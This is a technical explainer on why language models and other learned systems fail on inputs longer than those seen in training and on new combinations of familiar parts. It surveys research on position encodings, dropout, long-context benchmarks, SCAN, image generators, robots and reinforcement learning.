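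SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, failed on prompts longer than those it was trained on. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, tested it on tasks it had to learn from examples in its prompt. Its score fell from 78.2 out of 100 with prompts of 64,000 tokens, the longest it had trained on, to 4.6 with prompts of 128,000 tokens.

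Llama 3.1 8B accepts up to 128,000 tokens, but its accuracy can drop well before that limit. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) gave the model the values of 50 variables and asked for the sum of three of them. It was right 96% of the time. When they put unrelated essays between the values and the question, lengthening the input to about 7,000 tokens, accuracy fell to 37%.

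An input longer than any seen in training lies outside the support of the training distribution, like the infrared images in section 1. Reweighting can't help, because the training data has no examples of that length to weight more heavily. Developers need either longer training texts or some reason to expect that what a model learned on short texts will work on long ones.

A long input that fits in the context window is usually within the support of the training distribution, because training included at least some texts of that length. Such texts may still be rare in the training data, so giving them more weight during training can help.

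### How attention uses position

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, networks in which each token gathers information from earlier tokens through a step called attention. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The score s of an earlier token is the product of its key with the current token's query, divided by a constant. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1:

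weight of token j = e^(s_j) / Σ e^(s_i)

The result is an average of the values with these weights.

This formula does not account for word order. It would give the word "yesterday" the same result after "the dog bit the man" as after "the man bit the dog". Developers therefore add information about position. Some older models, such as GPT-2, learned a separate list of numbers for each position. GPT-2 has 1,024 of these lists, so a list added for position 1,025 would contain untrained values.

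Llama, Mistral and many other models use rotary encoding instead. It treats each query and key as a series of pairs of numbers, and rotates every pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. In a common version, where a query has d numbers, pair i at position m turns by

m · 10,000^(−2i/d) radians

When both the query and the key rotate, their product depends only on the difference between their angles. The score therefore reflects how far apart two tokens are, wherever they are in the text.

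With d = 128, the fastest pair turns 57° per token, so it goes through every angle many times in even a short text. The slowest pair needs about 54,000 tokens for a full turn. In training texts of 4,096 tokens, it never turns more than 27° between two tokens, but between tokens 32,000 apart it turns 212°. Training never adjusted the queries and keys for such angles, so the resulting scores can be badly wrong. A token's weight before normalisation grows exponentially with its score, so a score that is too high by only 5 makes that weight 148 times too large.

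Attention also spreads out as the text grows, even if every angle is familiar. Suppose the one relevant token scores 10 higher than all the others, which score the same:

| Other tokens | Weight of the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 85% |
| 32,000 | 41% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% |

To keep 85% of the weight among a million other tokens, the relevant token's score would need to exceed theirs by 15.5 instead of 10. Some developers therefore multiply all the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

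### Stretching positions and training on longer texts

Position interpolation, a method from 2023, scales down the positions in a long text to fit the trained range. To extend a model from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, developers divide every position by 8, so position 32,000 becomes 4,000. The slowest-rotating pair of dimensions then turns 26° over 32,000 tokens, which is within the range it covered in training.

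This change makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart, because they are now an eighth of a position apart and the fastest pair turns 7° between them instead of 57°. The model was also not trained on fractional positions, but these lie between positions it knows, and a fairly short period of fine-tuning is usually enough for it to adjust. A later method, YaRN, stretches mainly the slow pairs and leaves the fast ones unchanged, because the fast pairs never reach angles outside those seen in training.

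YaRN raised SmolLM3's score at 128,000 tokens from 4.6 to 83.3, so unfamiliar rotation angles in the position encoding evidently caused most of the failure at that length. Even with YaRN, the score fell to 57.4 at 512,000 tokens, eight times the trained length.

Developers can also train on longer texts so that fewer inputs exceed the lengths seen in training. They usually do this late in pretraining because long texts require much more computation. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so a text of 32,768 tokens requires 64 times as many comparisons as one of 4,096. For SmolLM3, the additional training used 100 billion tokens. The long texts should also contain answers that depend on distant passages. If developers just join short articles end to end, the model gets little practice using information from 30,000 tokens earlier.

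### Which tasks extend to greater length

Even when the positions in an input are familiar, a model may have learned a rule that works only at the lengths in its training data. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which models learned to add 15-digit numbers but couldn't add 20-digit ones. Increasing model size from 50 million to 3 billion parameters didn't help. Training on 30-digit numbers did allow models to add 60-digit ones.

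The RASP-L conjecture, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the best-known account of which tasks transformers can perform on inputs longer than those seen in training. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer can compute, and RASP-L is a restricted version that rules out most arithmetic on positions. According to the conjecture, a transformer will perform a task on longer inputs if and only if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length.

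A short program of this kind can decide whether a text has more a's than b's by counting both letters and comparing the totals, and the same program works for ten letters or ten thousand. Adding two long numbers written in the usual way is harder because the program has to match each digit of one number with the corresponding digit of the other, which requires calculating with positions.

Huang and colleagues later proved a version of the conjecture for C-RASP, a related language that has counting operations. Their result guarantees that an idealised learner will succeed once the training texts are long enough, but it doesn't specify how long they must be.

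Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can take the size of a C-RASP program and return a training length that is always sufficient, even for programs that correspond to transformers with only two layers. Their proof turns equations in whole numbers into C-RASP programs. Each program accepts a text only if the text encodes a solution, so an equation with no solution gives a program that rejects everything. If the training length were computable, checking all texts up to that length would show whether the equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for every equation.

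The outlook is slightly better for transformers that compute with a fixed number of digits, as real ones do. Yang and colleagues proved that a sufficient training length exists for them, but that it grows exponentially with the size of the program, and that some programs require texts that long. Many useful tasks need much shorter texts, but because of these worst cases, a developer can't infer from success at 100,000 tokens that a model will succeed at 200,000.

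Transformers may not share what they learn across input lengths, even when all those lengths are in the training data. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add a series of numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by a number such as 5. In transformers, examples of one length did little to improve performance at other lengths and sometimes made it worse. Recurrent networks, which update a fixed-size memory after each token, did share what they learned across lengths. The networks that shared more between trained lengths also tended to do better on series longer than those in training.

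A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but longer problems can need more steps in a row. To get around this, looped transformers run the same layers repeatedly. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied small looped models trained on inputs of up to 12 tokens, where each token required one more step along a chain of facts. On inputs of 20 tokens, one model still took the right step at the 14th token about 94% of the time. The models became unreliable on much longer chains because they rarely corrected an early mistake. Chat models more often write out intermediate steps, which gives them more computation but also makes the context longer.

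### When a few long examples beat many short ones

In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) asked how a developer with a fixed number of training tokens should balance the number of examples against their length.

One task is to decide whether a string contains every letter of a 15-letter alphabet. No string shorter than 15 letters can. A random string of 15 letters contains all of them about three times in a million, while a random string of 60 does so 78% of the time. A developer using random 15-letter strings would need over 300,000 of them to expect one positive example.

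Their general result follows the same reasoning. Suppose a text may have to pass through C stages before it reveals every difference between the trained model and the correct rule, and that each random token moves it to the next stage with a probability of at least 1/s, where s is the number of different tokens. Let a(K) be the probability of at least C successes in K such attempts. With N training texts of up to K tokens, the error on longer texts is, with high probability, at most

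constant / (N · a(K))

Suppose there are two possible tokens and C = 10. Then a(10) is 1/1,024 and a(20) is 0.59, so doubling the length from 10 to 20 tokens reduces the number of texts needed by a factor of 600. Doubling it again to 40 tokens raises a(K) almost to 1, but reduces the number of texts by only a further factor of 1.7. After that point, the developer should use the remaining tokens for more texts.

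Henry and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained small transformers and tested them on strings five times as long as those in training. More complicated tasks required longer training examples, while the size of the network made little difference. The tasks were artificial, and the proofs cover only transformers without position encodings. The proofs' constants are also too large to calculate how long the training texts should be for a real language model.

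If a definition on page 2 of a contract changes the meaning of a clause on page 60, a model trained only on two-page contracts probably won't learn to handle that, however many of them it is trained on. A developer with a limited budget should make sure that at least some training texts are long enough to contain the relationships that matter.

### Training for too long at one length

In October 2026, Vasylenko and colleagues reported that more training on texts of a fixed length can make a transformer worse on longer texts. They trained 400-million-parameter models on 2,000-token texts and tested them with RULER, a set of artificial long-text tasks such as finding planted sentences and tracking the values of variables.

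With weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, performance on longer texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without it, performance peaked at 44,000 steps with a RULER score 55% higher, but by the end of training the score had fallen to almost half its peak. A developer who tested only on held-out texts of 2,000 tokens could easily miss this decline.

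Dropout greatly reduced the problem. Vasylenko and colleagues also gave an earlier version of SmolLM3, which had trained only on texts of up to 4,000 tokens, another billion tokens of training at the same length. These are its RULER scores, with 30% dropout where they used it:

| Further training | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
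| Dropout in the usual place | 76.1 | 22.5 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after normalisation | 74.1 | 50.6 | 40.2 | 25.5 |
| The same, with variance correction | 77.8 | 54.3 | 44.1 | 27.4 |

All four models used a sliding window, which limits attention in the layers with rotary encoding to the previous 4,000 tokens. This kept the rotation angles within the range seen in training, yet without dropout the score at 8,000 tokens was still only 1.1, so position encoding can't fully explain failure beyond the trained length.

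The place of the dropout step matters because transformers repeatedly normalise their internal numbers, dividing them by their typical size. Dropout sets some numbers to zero and enlarges the rest to keep the average unchanged, but this increases their typical size. If normalisation comes next, it divides by too much. The average signal shrinks to

1 / √(1 + κp/(1 − p))

of its normal value, where p is the fraction dropped and κ is the mean square of the numbers that dropout affects, relative to the mean square of the total. With p = 0.3 and κ = 0.5, the signal is 9% weaker in training than in use, when dropout is off. The usual arrangement thus creates a small distribution shift inside the network. Applying dropout after normalisation keeps the average the same, and the corrected version also keeps the spread about the same.

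Zhou and colleagues had earlier found that 20% dropout severely reduced a model's ability to add longer numbers. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute this to where the dropout was placed, which may explain why the results conflict.

Dropout lowers scores at the trained length, where the best version lost 5.7 points. That version also scored far lower at 8,000 tokens (54.3) than at 4,000 (77.8). Training on long texts still seems to be the better choice within the lengths those texts cover, if a developer has the resources for it. On the test of learning from examples, SmolLM3 with YaRN and 100 billion tokens of additional training scored 83.3 at 128,000 tokens. A version with dropout, scaled attention and only 1.5 billion tokens of additional training scored 74.1. At 512,000 tokens, however, the version with dropout scored 76.2 and the one with YaRN scored 57.4.

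### Doing worse inside the window

Du and colleagues tested whether a model could find the relevant passage in a long input and still get the answer wrong. Developers had long assumed that models fail on long inputs because they can't find that passage.

In one study, researchers split short problems into evidence and a question, put padding between them, and kept everything else the same. The problems were sums of three variables, school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any difference from the original as a failure.

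With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as with short inputs, but its accuracy in answering the same problems was 24.2 points lower. On the sums, most of the drop in accuracy came within the first 7,000 tokens. Over that range, Llama lost 59 points of accuracy but only 8 points on recitation, and Mistral 7B lost 44 points of accuracy and 2 points on recitation.

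The essays could have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. Losses were generally smaller, but with 30,000 blank tokens Llama still lost 48 points on the sums and Mistral lost 30 on mathematics. They then masked the padding completely, so that the model gave it no attention at all. The only remaining difference from the short version was the distance between the evidence and the question:

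| Task | Llama, no padding | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no padding | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of three variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Masked tokens can't distract a model or spread its attention, so the likely cause is position. Long distances between tokens are rare even in long training texts. A text of 32,768 tokens has 32,767 pairs of neighbouring tokens but only 2,768 pairs that are 30,000 apart, and most training texts are much shorter. Du and colleagues also link their result to earlier work on the uneven distribution of positions in training.

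Longer inputs can reduce accuracy even when the evidence is right next to the question. In another experiment, researchers put 30,000 blank tokens before the evidence and left the question directly after it. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. Both models use rotary encoding, which represents relative position, so the evidence and the question had the same positional relationship as in the short version. The models were probably giving some of their attention to the blank tokens.

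These are small models from 2024, and larger models of that time did much better. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost nothing on the sums, 7.0 points on mathematics and 1.0 on multiple choice, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on mathematics. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on multiple choice, but its figures are less reliable because its results for sums and programming are identical at every length, probably due to a copying error. Du and colleagues didn't measure exact recitation in the larger models, which sometimes refused to recite long inputs.

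Their remedy is to have the model recite the relevant evidence first, then answer the question in a new prompt that contains only what it recited. Here is Mistral's accuracy on mathematics with essays as padding:

| Padding (tokens) | Direct answer | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| 3,750 | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| 15,000 | 41.6% | 69.1% |
| 26,250 | 35.5% | 66.7% |

Reciting added 5.6 points even without padding, so shortening the input doesn't explain the whole 31-point gain at the greatest length. On two question-answering tasks from RULER, GPT-4o gained at most 4 points. The method also depends on the model finding everything it needs, because the second prompt omits whatever the model failed to recite. These omissions lowered the smaller models' accuracy on RULER.

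Some products now use a related idea. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, the company's coding tool can keep notes when the context window fills up and search earlier parts of the session. The model can then return to a test result from hours earlier without keeping the entire session in its context window.

### How the surrounding text matters

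Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and found that all became less reliable as inputs grew. Chroma has a commercial interest in this result because it sells software that retrieves relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything. But it has published its code, and its finding is consistent with the experiments by Du and colleagues.

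In the main test, the researchers hid a sentence in a collection of essays or research papers and asked the models a question about it. They tested eight input lengths and eleven positions for the sentence. Its position made no notable difference, but performance fell faster as the input grew longer when the sentence used different wording from the question.

They also added sentences that nearly answered the question. When the question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, one added sentence gave advice from a college professor. One such sentence lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The Claude models tended to answer that they couldn't tell, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

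All 18 models Chroma tested did better when it shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. Chroma has no explanation for this. This result means that a test with random filler may overestimate how well a model will handle real documents.

Another experiment used 306 questions about past conversations. The models did much better with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens, than with the full history of about 113,000 tokens. Letting the models reason before answering improved both scores but didn't close the gap. This comparison is closer to ordinary use, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length because the full history also contains misleading passages. All these models are now more than a year old.

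### Retrieval scores at a million tokens

Newer models are much better at finding things in very long inputs. A common test is MRCR, in which a long conversation contains several similar requests, for instance eight for a poem about rain, and the model has to reproduce its answer to the third. The companies' own pages, OpenAI's announcement and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, give these scores:

| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
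|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 66.3% | 55.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 98.5% | 98.1% |

Meta lists the same scores for GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI does, so the two companies' figures are probably comparable. In the longest range, OpenAI's score rose 22.5 points from one model to the next, and Meta's rose 42.6. LLM Reference dates Muse Spark 1.2 to August 5, 2026, so Meta's improvement took at most four months.

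The rise since the start of the year is harder to measure. BestHub's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* gives 36.6% for the older GPT-5.4 but is inconsistent about whether that score is for a million tokens or 128,000 to 256,000.

A model that scores 98% on MRCR can evidently find a passage among a million tokens and copy it. The test doesn't require the model to reason from the passage, which Llama and Mistral failed to do in Du and colleagues' experiments. GPT-6 Astra may well be better at such reasoning, but its MRCR score isn't evidence of that.

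Results on GraphWalks suggest that performance on long inputs depends on the task as well as the length. The input in this test is a long list of links between nodes. One version asks which nodes link directly to a given node, and another asks the model to explore outwards from a node step by step. According to Agentpedia, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the direct question with a million tokens but 79.4 on the exploration. The inputs were about equally long, so length alone can't explain the difference.

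Mythos 5's score on the GraphWalks exploration task fell from 91.1 with 256,000 tokens to 79.4 with a longer input. As Chroma points out, a longer GraphWalks input has a larger graph, which makes the problem harder, so the score could have fallen even if length itself had no effect.

Companies also choose different tests, which makes their results hard to compare. ProgramBench is the only long-context test listed in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, so the card contains no retrieval score to compare with those of OpenAI and Meta.

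### A test that changes only the length

Suppose a law firm wants to know whether a model can answer questions about files of up to 500,000 tokens. It can test this as follows:

1. Collect 200 real questions that a passage of about 1,000 tokens is enough to answer, and mark the passage.
2. Build versions of 1,000, 32,000, 128,000 and 500,000 tokens by adding other documents from the firm's files. Check that none of them answers the question or changes the answer. Keep the documents whole, since shuffled text may be easier.
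3. Put the passage near the start, in the middle and near the end equally often at every length.
4. Ask each question directly. In a separate run, ask the model to quote the passage. In a third, ask it to quote the passage and then answer from the quotation alone in a new prompt.
5. Count refusals and answers of "I can't tell" separately from wrong answers.

The firm should add near-miss passages, such as a similar clause from another contract, only in a separate test. Otherwise it won't know whether the length or the misleading clause caused an error.

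Here are some invented results:

| Input length (tokens) | Correct when asked directly | Passage quoted correctly | Correct after quoting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 32,000 | 93% | 99% | 94% |
| 128,000 | 87% | 98% | 93% |
| 500,000 | 70% | 74% | 71% |

Because the questions are the same at every length, the firm can count how many answers changed. If 20 went from right to wrong between 1,000 and 128,000 tokens and 4 went from wrong to right, accuracy fell by 8 points, with a margin of error of about 5. The drop of 2 points at 32,000 tokens could easily be due to chance.

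At 128,000 tokens, the model nearly always finds the passage but doesn't always use it properly, and having it quote the passage before answering recovers most of the lost accuracy. At 500,000 tokens, it often fails to find the passage, so quoting first barely helps. For files of that size, the firm should use a search tool to select the relevant documents, or split the file and run the question on each part separately.

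## Handling new combinations of familiar parts

A model can be trained on every part of a task and still fail when the parts are combined in a new way. A robot that has learned to pick up a blue cube and to put things on a green plate may not be able to put the blue cube on the green plate. Compositional generalisation means performing correctly on such new combinations.

Suppose a company trains an image generator on four shapes and eight colours, which make 32 combinations. Its training images include only these eight:

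| | Red | Orange | Yellow | Green | Blue | Purple | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | ✓ | | | | ✓ | | | |
| Square | | ✓ | | | | ✓ | | |
| Triangle | | | ✓ | | | | ✓ | |
| Star | | | | ✓ | | | | ✓ |

Every shape and every colour appears in the training data, so a developer who checked them separately would find nothing missing, but 24 of the 32 combinations are absent. Importance weighting can't help with a red star, for example, because red stars are outside the support of the training distribution, even though it includes other red shapes and stars of other colours.

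This grid also contains a spurious feature. Each colour occurs with only one shape, so a model can fit the training data by choosing the shape from the colour and ignoring the requested shape. Such a model would draw a red circle when asked for a red star.

Ten attributes with eight values each can combine in more than a billion ways, too many for anyone to collect an example of each. Eight images, however, are enough to include every value once.

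### Building a test

Developers should choose which combinations to hold out before training, and check that each part still appears in the training set. If the training set had no stars, a failure on red stars would not show whether the model can combine familiar parts.

Tests of new combinations should also keep close relatives of each test combination out of the training data. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tests models on chains of four or five functions that transform a string of letters. It puts all orderings of the same functions in either the training set or the test set, and drops any chain in which one of the functions doesn't affect the final answer.

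A model can pass a test of some combinations without combining anything, because a single operation gives the same result. For example, flipping a picture vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180°, so a model that has learned to rotate doesn't need to combine the two flips. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, looked for such cases by comparing each program with tens of thousands of shorter ones.

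The developers should next measure how accurately the model applies each function on its own. If it applies each one correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it should get about 94% of pairs right (0.97 × 0.97). Only a score below that is evidence that the model has trouble combining functions.

A new pairing is also different from a longer chain. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, point out that researchers often confuse compositional generalisation with length generalisation. Here are invented results for a test that separates them:

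| Test | Expected from single functions | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| One function | – | 97% |
| Two functions, pair seen in training | 94% | 94% |
| Two functions, new pair | 94% | 71% |
| Four functions, all neighbouring pairs seen in training | 89% | 86% |

This model handles longer chains about as well as its single-function accuracy predicts, but it does badly on new pairs. Its developers should add more pairs to the training data before they add longer chains.

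### SCAN and the word "jump"

The best-known early test is SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands with the actions that carry them out. "Jump twice" means two jumps, and "jump around right" means turning right and jumping, four times over. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, used it to test recurrent networks, the usual architecture for language before transformers:

| Commands held out of training | Best accuracy |
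|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| All that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| All that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

The networks were trained on "jump" only as a command by itself, but on "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of command. A person who knew what "jump" and "run twice" meant would have no trouble with "jump twice".

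The difference between "jump" and "turn left" comes from the training data. The left-turn action also occurred in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had been trained on longer sequences that included it. The jump action occurred only as the answer to "jump".

When Lake and Baroni added 8 commands that combined "jump" with other words to the training set, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. Much of the failure was therefore due to poor coverage in the training data, although a network that had learned the rule for "twice" wouldn't have needed the extra examples. Even the successful networks made odd mistakes, and one could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

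These results predate current language models. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, but their errors still followed no clear rule. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported that an architecture that handles a word's grammatical role separately from its meaning did much better than other recurrent networks. SCAN has been public for nine years, so a current language model could score highly because its training data included the test examples.

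### More combinations or more images

A developer who can afford a fixed number of training examples has to choose between more combinations and more examples of each. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, tested this choice with diffusion models, which generate a picture by gradually removing noise. They trained small models from scratch on simple drawings, using grids such as the one with four shapes and eight colours. Every model in this comparison had about 15,000 training images:

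| Average number of colours seen with each shape | Accuracy on held-out combinations |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 40% |
| 4 | 59% to 100% |
| 6 or more | 100% |

With two colours per shape, the training data covered 8 of the 32 combinations, with about 1,875 images of each. With six colours per shape, it covered 24, with about 625 images of each. The models did far better with six colours, although they saw each combination a third as often. Adding images without adding combinations gave no consistent gain.

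Most other pairs of attributes followed the same pattern. When the model had to draw a given number of objects in a given colour, it drew the right number in 38.2% of held-out cases after training on a quarter of the combinations and in 97.4% after training on three quarters.

The exception was combining shape with number. Even with three quarters of the combinations in training, the shapes were right only 10.0% of the time and the number 46.4%. Most of these pictures had touching objects, which the scoring software merged into one, so the scores may reflect the spacing of the objects as much as the ability to combine shape with number.

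These models handled new combinations of attributes much better than new attribute values. A model trained on most combinations of position and size drew the right size 99.7% of the time for unseen combinations, but only 21.8% of the time when the size itself was outside the training range. Training data that covers many combinations therefore still needs to cover the full range of each attribute.

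### Robots and matching colours

Experiments with robots show what happens when training covers very few of the possible combinations. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their real robot had cubes and plates in the same four colours. They gave it 20 demonstrations of each matching pair, such as the blue cube on the blue plate, and none of the other 12 pairs.

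After ordinary fine-tuning, the robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on the matching pairs and 9 of 60 on the others. When told to put the blue cube on the green plate, it picked up the right cube but put it on the blue plate. In the demonstrations, a robot holding a blue cube always went to the blue plate, so the model could predict the destination from the image without using the instruction.

Their remedy, CRAFT, takes an image from a demonstration and pairs it with a changed instruction, such as "blue cube, green plate". Nobody has recorded the right movement for that pair, but there are recordings of the robot placing something on the green plate. The method works as follows:

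1. The model computes two lists of numbers, one for the skill it needs now and one for what the camera shows.
2. Training combines the skill numbers from the changed instruction with the camera numbers from a real green-plate demonstration.
3. The model must then predict the movement in that demonstration, which it can do only if the skill numbers represent "place on the green plate".

With CRAFT, the robot succeeded in 43 of 60 trials on the new pairs and still succeeded in 19 of 20 on the old ones. In simulation, the same robot model's success rate on new pairs rose from 8.4% to 84.2%, but it reached only 62.6% on new combinations when the task also included pressing a coloured button. CRAFT requires a fixed order of operations and a demonstration of every skill.

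A remedy that takes fewer resources may be available when the developers can still choose what to demonstrate. For example, the 80 demonstrations could have included five of each of the 16 pairs. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, but the results with image generators suggest that it would help.

### Writing training data for combinations of skills

Developers working with text first have to decide what the parts are, because text has no neat grid of shapes and colours. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) labels existing instructions with the skills they require, such as calculation or debugging, and groups skills that often occur together into a tree. Its method, STEPS, picks skills that add as much variety as possible while staying in related branches, and a language model writes new examples that need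 all of them.

They fine-tuned models on 4,000 such examples and tested them on WildBench, a set of difficult user requests that another model grades:

| Model, already tuned to follow instructions | Before | Randomly combined skills | STEPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.4 | 39.6 | 45.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.2 | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.6 | 10.3 | 29.0 |

Random combinations hurt performance, perhaps because many made little sense. The gains from STEPS were small, though they were much larger for models that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. Almost any good examples should help such models. WildBench doesn't hold out particular combinations, so a higher score isn't direct evidence of compositional generalisation.

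Wei and colleagues also built a test that requires agents to use between two and seven skills at once, scored out of 10. GPT-5.2's score fell from 8.69 with two skills to 8.17 with seven, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 7.87 to 6.81. These declines are moderate, and much smaller than either model's lead over the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored about 5 throughout.

Developers can also combine separately trained models by multiplying their token probabilities. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) proves that this works if at most one skill applies at each step and certain other conditions hold.

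### How errors add up over many steps

Long tasks can fail even when the model handles every pairing. If each step is right 98% of the time, errors are independent and any error spoils the result, the chance of completing twenty steps is

0.98²⁰ = 67%

If errors at each step are independent, a model that is right 98% of the time at each step has a 13% chance of finishing a hundred steps without a mistake. To finish twenty steps 90% of the time, it would need to be right 99.5% of the time at each step.

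Accuracy on single steps can also be misleading if long tasks contain a different mixture of steps. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, proved a limit that covers both problems:

chance of failure ≤ C · ε

Here ε is the error rate on single steps in training. For each kind of step, we can divide the number of times it is expected in a long task by its share of the single-step training data. C is the largest of these ratios. If a twenty-step task has the same mixture of steps as the training data, C is 20. With ε at 2%, the chance of failure is then at most 40%, compared with 33% if errors are independent.

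Now suppose a model always fails at one kind of step, such as switching from inserting items to deleting them. That step makes up 1% of the single-step examples but 10% of the steps in real tasks. Because the model's single-step accuracy is 99%, we would expect it to complete 82% of twenty-step tasks, but it will actually complete 0.9²⁰, or 12%. C is 200 in this case, so the limit is above 100% and does not guarantee anything.

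*Faith and Fate* (Dziri and colleagues, 2023, cited by He and colleagues) represented problems as graphs of the calculations they require and showed that transformers can do worse as the graphs become more complex. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) argues more broadly that models that write out their reasoning produce steps resembling those in their training data, and that this stops working when the task, length or format differs enough. The evidence comes from language models trained from scratch in an artificial environment. The researchers could therefore control exactly what each model had seen, but the models lacked the broad pretraining of a commercial system.

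Models may be able to notice their own mistakes. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes checking and correcting as behaviours that models acquire through reinforcement learning. If a model with 98% accuracy per step repaired four out of five of its errors, its accuracy would rise to 99.6% per step, and its success rate over twenty steps would rise from 67% to 92%. But a model that has learned a wrong rule may apply the same rule when it checks, so self-correction might not help with the step that always fails.

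Chen and colleagues also found that models solved more mathematics problems when the prompt split each problem into simpler questions. The models evidently had much of the necessary knowledge but didn't always combine it correctly.

### Whether reinforcement learning teaches composition

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills or only makes it better at combinations it could already manage.

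Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed an experiment to find out. They taught Llama 3.1 8B 25 functions that transform strings, with meaningless names such as func_16 so that the model couldn't guess what a function did. They then gave it further training without showing the definitions again, and tested it on combinations of functions that it had not met in this later training:

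| Further training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Supervised training on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

In the supervised version, the model trained on its own correct solutions to the pairs. Reinforcement learning on the same pairs worked far better and also raised accuracy on chains of four functions from 1% to 15%. The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, provided the model had already learned the puzzle's basic operations.

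The model's accuracy still fell faster with depth than independent errors would predict. Its 64% accuracy on pairs corresponds to 80% per function, which would give 51% on three functions, but its actual accuracy was 27%.

Ma and Anand reached nearly the opposite conclusion with programs that transform coloured grids. They count a model as successful if any of 64 attempts is right. An 8-billion-parameter model had an 18.3% success rate on new two-step programs after supervised training on two-step examples with no shortcut, but 0.6% after training on examples with shortcuts. When the model was trained only on single steps before reinforcement learning, the rate was 0%. When it had already learned some two-step programs, reinforcement learning added only 2.1 percentage points and didn't help with programs of three or four steps.

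*Select and Improve* (2026) falls between these results. Reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if the supervised training had included some two-part examples.

The starting success rate may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If 5% of its attempts succeed, it will get at least one right answer on 56% of problems, which gives training correct attempts to reinforce. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, it will get a right answer on only 0.16% of problems. Yuan and colleagues' model already solved about 5% of three-function problems before this training and trained on easier two-function problems, whereas Ma and Anand's model started with a success rate of zero.

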